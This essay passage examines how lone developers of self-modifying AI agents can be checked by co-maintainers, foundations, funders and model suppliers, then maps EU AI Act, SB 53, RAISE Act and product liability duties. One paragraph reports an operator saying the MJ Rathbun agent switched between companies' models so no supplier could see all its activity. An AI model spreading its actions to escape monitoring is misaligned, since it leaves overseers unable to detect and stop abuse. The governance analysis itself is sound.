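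| Foundation ownership | The board of a non-profit that owns the repository and accounts | A change or release that breaks the foundation's rules | Legal ownership of the project, and months of preparation | The foundation may react to bad publicity more than to harm |
| Funder's contract | A grant-maker or investor | A broken condition, checked before each payment | Legal fees and some freedom to change plans | The funder may overlook problems to protect a success story, or threaten to withhold money over something unrelated |
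| Supplier's cut-off | The company that hosts the agent or supplies its model | An unpaid bill, a complaint or a breach of the supplier's terms | Nothing to set up, but service can end without much warning | The supplier may tolerate a profitable customer or be harder on a competitor |

A co-maintainer is usually the best choice for disputed changes, because they can understand the code and block one change without closing the project. Adding people to share the work, as OpenClaw did, doesn't by itself give anyone the power to block a change. The co-maintainer needs a veto that the developer can't remove alone, such as a release key whose signature the server requires for any listed change.

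A developer can give this power to a foundation, which can outlast a friendship. It owns the project's name, website and accounts, so a developer who leaves with a copy of the code has to find new users. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, also has a useful rule that a qualified contributor can veto a change to the code, but only with a technical reason.

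An Apache release needs at least three votes in favour and more votes for than against, and no one can veto it. A project with one developer couldn't get three votes, so joining a large foundation usually means finding other contributors first. The developer could set up a small foundation instead, but would still have the last word if they were its only director or could dismiss the others.

If a funder pays the full grant on the first day, it may later sue over a broken condition, but that probably won't stop the agent. Paying in instalments works better, because a funder has real influence only while the developer is waiting for money. The contract could, for example, require the funder to withhold the next payment if a change on the agreed list goes live without an outside ruling. But a developer with other income can still carry on, so the contract works best when the funder also controls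 the agent's hosting account.

Most developers have already given a supplier the power to stop them, perhaps without realizing it. The company that provides the agent's language model can close the developer's account within minutes. But it normally sees only what the agent sends to the model, so it doesn't know that the critic objected. Its terms protect the supplier and the public from certain kinds of misuse, but don't cover whether the developer ruled fairly on an objection.

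Developers can also spread their work over several suppliers. According to Shambaugh, the operator of MJ Rathbun said that the agent had switched between models from different companies so that no one company could see everything it was doing. A developer can also run an open-weight model on their own computer, which leaves no model supplier to cut them off. A supplier is therefore a useful last resort against serious abuse, but a poor judge of individual objections.

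### Making the switch usable

The agreement with a co-maintainer can be short. In this invented example, the developer writes to the holder, and a third person, Priya, breaks ties:

> You may block any change on the attached list by giving me a written reason. I will send you each change before it goes live. A blocked change won't go live until you withdraw the block or Priya overrules it. I can't replace you or Priya while a block is open. If either of you leaves, nothing on the list goes live until we all agree on a successor.

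The written reason gives other people something to judge, which OpenAI's directors largely failed to provide. Without the rule on replacements, a developer could respond to an unwelcome veto by replacing the co-maintainer with a more agreeable one. The last sentence covers vacancies, which might otherwise return the decision to the developer without anyone agreeing to it.

Priya's role is also limited in ways that protect the developer. A co-maintainer who could block changes forever would have great power over someone else's project and might use it to win an unrelated argument. The terms apply only to the list, and the developer can still switch the agent off without asking anyone.

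The co-maintainer who holds the switch should test it every few months by blocking a harmless change without warning and checking that it stays out. The switch may have stopped working because a setting changed or because the developer moved the agent to a server that doesn't require the signature. The test also shows how the developer reacts to a refusal when little is at stake. If the developer looks for a way around the block and finds one, the co-maintainer should find out how they did it and have someone else close the gap.

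## Checking what the law requires of a lone developer

Nearly every safeguard described so far depends on the developer agreeing to it. A legal duty does not, so anyone judging a one-person project should check whether one applies. The checks go in this order:

1. Is the system on the market or in service?
2. Is its use high-risk?
3. Is the developer above a size threshold?
4. Does a change to the system count as a new product?

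Most of the answers come from the European Union's AI Act, but size matters mainly under two American state laws. Laws on privacy, defamation and discrimination can apply regardless of the answers.

### On the market or in service

Most of the AI Act's duties fall on the "provider", who develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a provider can be a single person. A developer who supplies a system free in the course of a commercial activity still places it on the market, and one who uses their own system for its intended purpose puts it into service. The duties also apply to developers outside the EU if people use the system's output there.

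Research and testing before release are exempt, but testing in real-world conditions is not. A developer who lets an unfinished agent write to strangers therefore can't rely on this exemption by calling the project an experiment, which is what MJ Rathbun's operator called theirs. Another exemption removes the duties of users whose purposes are purely personal, so it may not help someone who also built the system.

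Systems released under free and open-source licences are exempt too, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or have to disclose that they are AI. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exemption surprisingly limited. Ordinarily, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the help the provider needs to comply, but developers who publish tools or components under a free licence don't have to sign such an agreement.

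### High-risk uses

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device, or because it has a listed use in one of eight areas. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement among the eight areas.

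Most systems are in neither group. When the European Commission was preparing the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The developer of an ordinary chatbot mainly has to tell people that they're talking to an AI.

A single feature can determine whether a tool is high-risk. In the examples in the European Commission's *Employment*, a tool that schedules job interviews is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, while a tool that ranks applicants' CVs is high-risk even if recruiters can override its rankings. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise tells employers that a tool that materially influences a decision is still high-risk when a human makes the final decision.

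The developer is the first to judge whether an exception applies, and has an interest in deciding that it does. But they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains. National authorities can ask for the assessment. The exception never covers a listed system that profiles people, according to *High-risk AI systems* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

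### Who assesses a high-risk system

A provider has to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before releasing it. This process, called a conformity assessment, has two main routes.

The first route is internal control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies their own quality management system and examines their own technical documentation. The second route adds a notified body, an outside organisation officially approved to assess such systems. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out which uses need which route, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets the dates.

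| Use | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, or recognising emotions | The provider, if they fully apply official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven areas, including hiring | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

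A lone developer can therefore sign off on their own hiring tool, although authorities can investigate it later. The Commission can require outside assessment in the other seven areas as well.

The duties were postponed partly because official standards were late. If none exist when the duties begin, a notified body will have to assess biometric systems. The provider can usually choose which body, and letting companies choose their own auditors weakened pollution audits in Gujarat.

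The Act requires a second person in one case. When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by matching a face in a crowd, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The European Commission's *Article 14* allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* describes the two-person rule as the only place where the Act specifies a number of people.

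The two people check individual matches, but one developer can still decide how to change the program that produces them. The same article requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output and stop it. It includes a warning about trusting AI too much, but none about a developer who dismisses an AI system's objections too readily.

### Size thresholds

The AI Act applies to high-risk systems even when the provider is small. The July amendment lets small companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Those without partner or linked companies can also simplify parts of their quality management. The required level of protection stays the same.

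California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead focus on companies that train the largest models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

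New York now uses the same thresholds. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that on 27 March 2026 the governor signed amendments replacing much of the law she had signed in December. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, would need 10¹¹ seconds, or roughly 3,200 years, to reach the threshold. A lone developer could reach it only by renting thousands of chips, and most start from a model that someone else trained. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that companies that only use others' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers.

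A developer who spends a weekend retraining a huge open-weight model would probably not count as a frontier developer under either law. Both laws include the original training and later adjustments when measuring the computing power used to train a model, but they define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.

Working alone does not by itself exempt a developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "person" to include individuals, so someone who trained a frontier model alone would have to publish a basic report about it and report serious safety incidents. However, the law's civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

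### When a change makes a new product

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

There is an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

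Suppose the developer of a CV-ranking agent documents that it may adjust the importance of each listed skill by up to 10%, as long as its error rates on a fixed test stay within stated limits. An adjustment within those limits is a planned change, but the agent teaching itself to score video interviews is not. A document allowing the agent to "improve itself in any way" would probably fail too, because it specifies neither the changes nor the performance. It is also uncertain whether an agent that edits its own code is "continuing to learn" in the legal sense.

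A small edit could turn an exempt system into a high-risk one. If an interview scheduler starts offering the earliest appointments to applicants with the strongest CVs, it is evaluating applicants, even if the developer still calls it a calendar tool. The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's instructions and sales materials, so the developer might argue that the purpose hadn't changed. That argument would be harder to sustain if the internal critic had objected that "this change ranks applicants".

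Systems put on the market before the high-risk duties begin don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. An ordinary program could keep this exemption for years, but a self-modifying agent could lose it quickly if it makes a significant change to its own design and its developer approves the change without reading it.

### Liability after harm

Someone harmed by an AI system may be able to claim compensation even if the developer broke none of these rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, applies through each member state's own law to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data by showing that a defect caused the harm, without showing that the developer was careless. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity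 is exempt.

The directive also covers changes made after a product's release. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product was released. That defence fails if the defect came from something within the manufacturer's control, either an update or the lack of one needed for safety. A substantial modification counts as a new release, even if it results from an AI system's continuous learning. An agent first sold in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules if it rewrote itself in 2027.

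People can't claim compensation under the directive for discrimination, damage to their reputation or purely financial loss when these occur alone. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool or a person defamed by an agent would have to rely on other laws.

### An ignored objection as evidence

Suppose an internal critic objects on 3 March that a change would let the agent delete customers' files without asking. The developer overrules the objection, and on 20 April the agent deletes a customer's family photographs.

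In a product liability claim, the objection could help show what the defect was and how it caused the loss. It would matter more in a negligence claim, where the customer has to prove carelessness, because it shows the developer had a warning about this exact danger seven weeks earlier. Under the new directive, a court can order a developer to hand over relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

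An overruled objection doesn't prove negligence, though. The critic may have raised 50 objections that month, most of them trivial, and the customer's lawyer will quote the one that turned out to be right. The developer's best protection is a dated ruling that answers the objection with a reason and a test result. A ruling made four seconds after the objection and without a reason would be very damaging.

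A developer who understands this may decide to keep no record, or to run no critic at all. American federal courts generally don't allow a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly from a similar concern that owners might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. That rule doesn't cover a warning given before the accident. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which may encourage companies to be frank, but those exemptions don't protect a hobbyist's log.

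Keeping no record also has legal risks. Courts can penalise someone who destroys evidence when a claim is likely. A high-risk system without the required documentation breaks the AI Act, and a court can presume a system was defective if it breached a safety requirement meant to prevent the harm. But a developer who never kept a log for a low-risk agent may have broken no rule, and anyone the agent harms will have less evidence. Courts could reduce this incentive to avoid keeping logs by giving developers credit for careful rulings, including those that turned out to be wrong.

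### Two systems from one developer

In this invented example, a developer in Spain builds two systems on the same self-modifying agent. The first is a hobby project that answers questions on a birdwatching forum, and its code is free. The second ranks CVs for ten small companies, which have paid a monthly fee since January 2027.

| Check | Birdwatching agent | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| On the market or in service? | Probably in service, because the developer uses it for its intended purpose | On the market |
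| High-risk? | No, but it must tell forum users that it is AI, despite its free licence | Yes, because it ranks applicants |
| Above a size threshold? | No | No, but the AI Act's high-risk duties have no minimum size |
| Who assesses it? | Nobody | The developer, through internal control |
| Does a change count as a new product? | Not under the AI Act, unless the change gives it a high-risk use | A significant design change after 2 December 2027 brings it under the high-risk duties; later substantial modifications need a new assessment |
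| What if it harms someone? | Probably outside the product liability rules while it is free and non-commercial, but negligence and defamation law still apply | Product liability covers some harms; rejected applicants would mainly need discrimination or privacy law |

The law demands much more paperwork for the hiring tool, but the developer remains the sole arbiter of objections in both projects.

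### Whether small developers should be exempt

Complying with the same rules takes a larger share of a lone developer's time than of a large company's. Rules that took 200 hours a year would use about 12% of a lone developer's working time, assuming 1,700 hours a year, but only 0.12% of the time of a company with 100 staff. Many hobbyists would give up. That would also be a loss for safety, because the published accounts of HIVE and the Infinity Machine are unusually candid about how self-modifying agents fail. Regulators also couldn't inspect every agent on a home computer, so strict rules might mostly burden people who were already careful.

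The drawback of an exemption based on size is that an agent's capacity for harm depends on its abilities and access, which have little to do with its developer's revenue. One person's agent can email as many strangers as a company's. XZ Utils shows how widely one volunteer's software can spread. Lone developers are also the least likely to have a colleague who can refuse a bad change, so the exemption applies where internal checks are weakest.

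In SB 53's findings, California's legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies, but warns that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year. Thresholds based on computing power make sense for a law about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, but they are a poor guide to whether an agent might defame someone or delete their files.

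The AI Act's focus on use is a better model for those everyday harms, even though its list leaves out agents like MJ Rathbun. Lawmakers could spare small developers most of the paperwork but keep a few simple duties for anyone whose agent acts on strangers. SB 53 already makes every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, publish a way for people to contact it. The same duty would cost a hobbyist almost nothing, and a careful operator would hear from a stranger in time to switch the agent off, though an anonymous one could ignore the duty.
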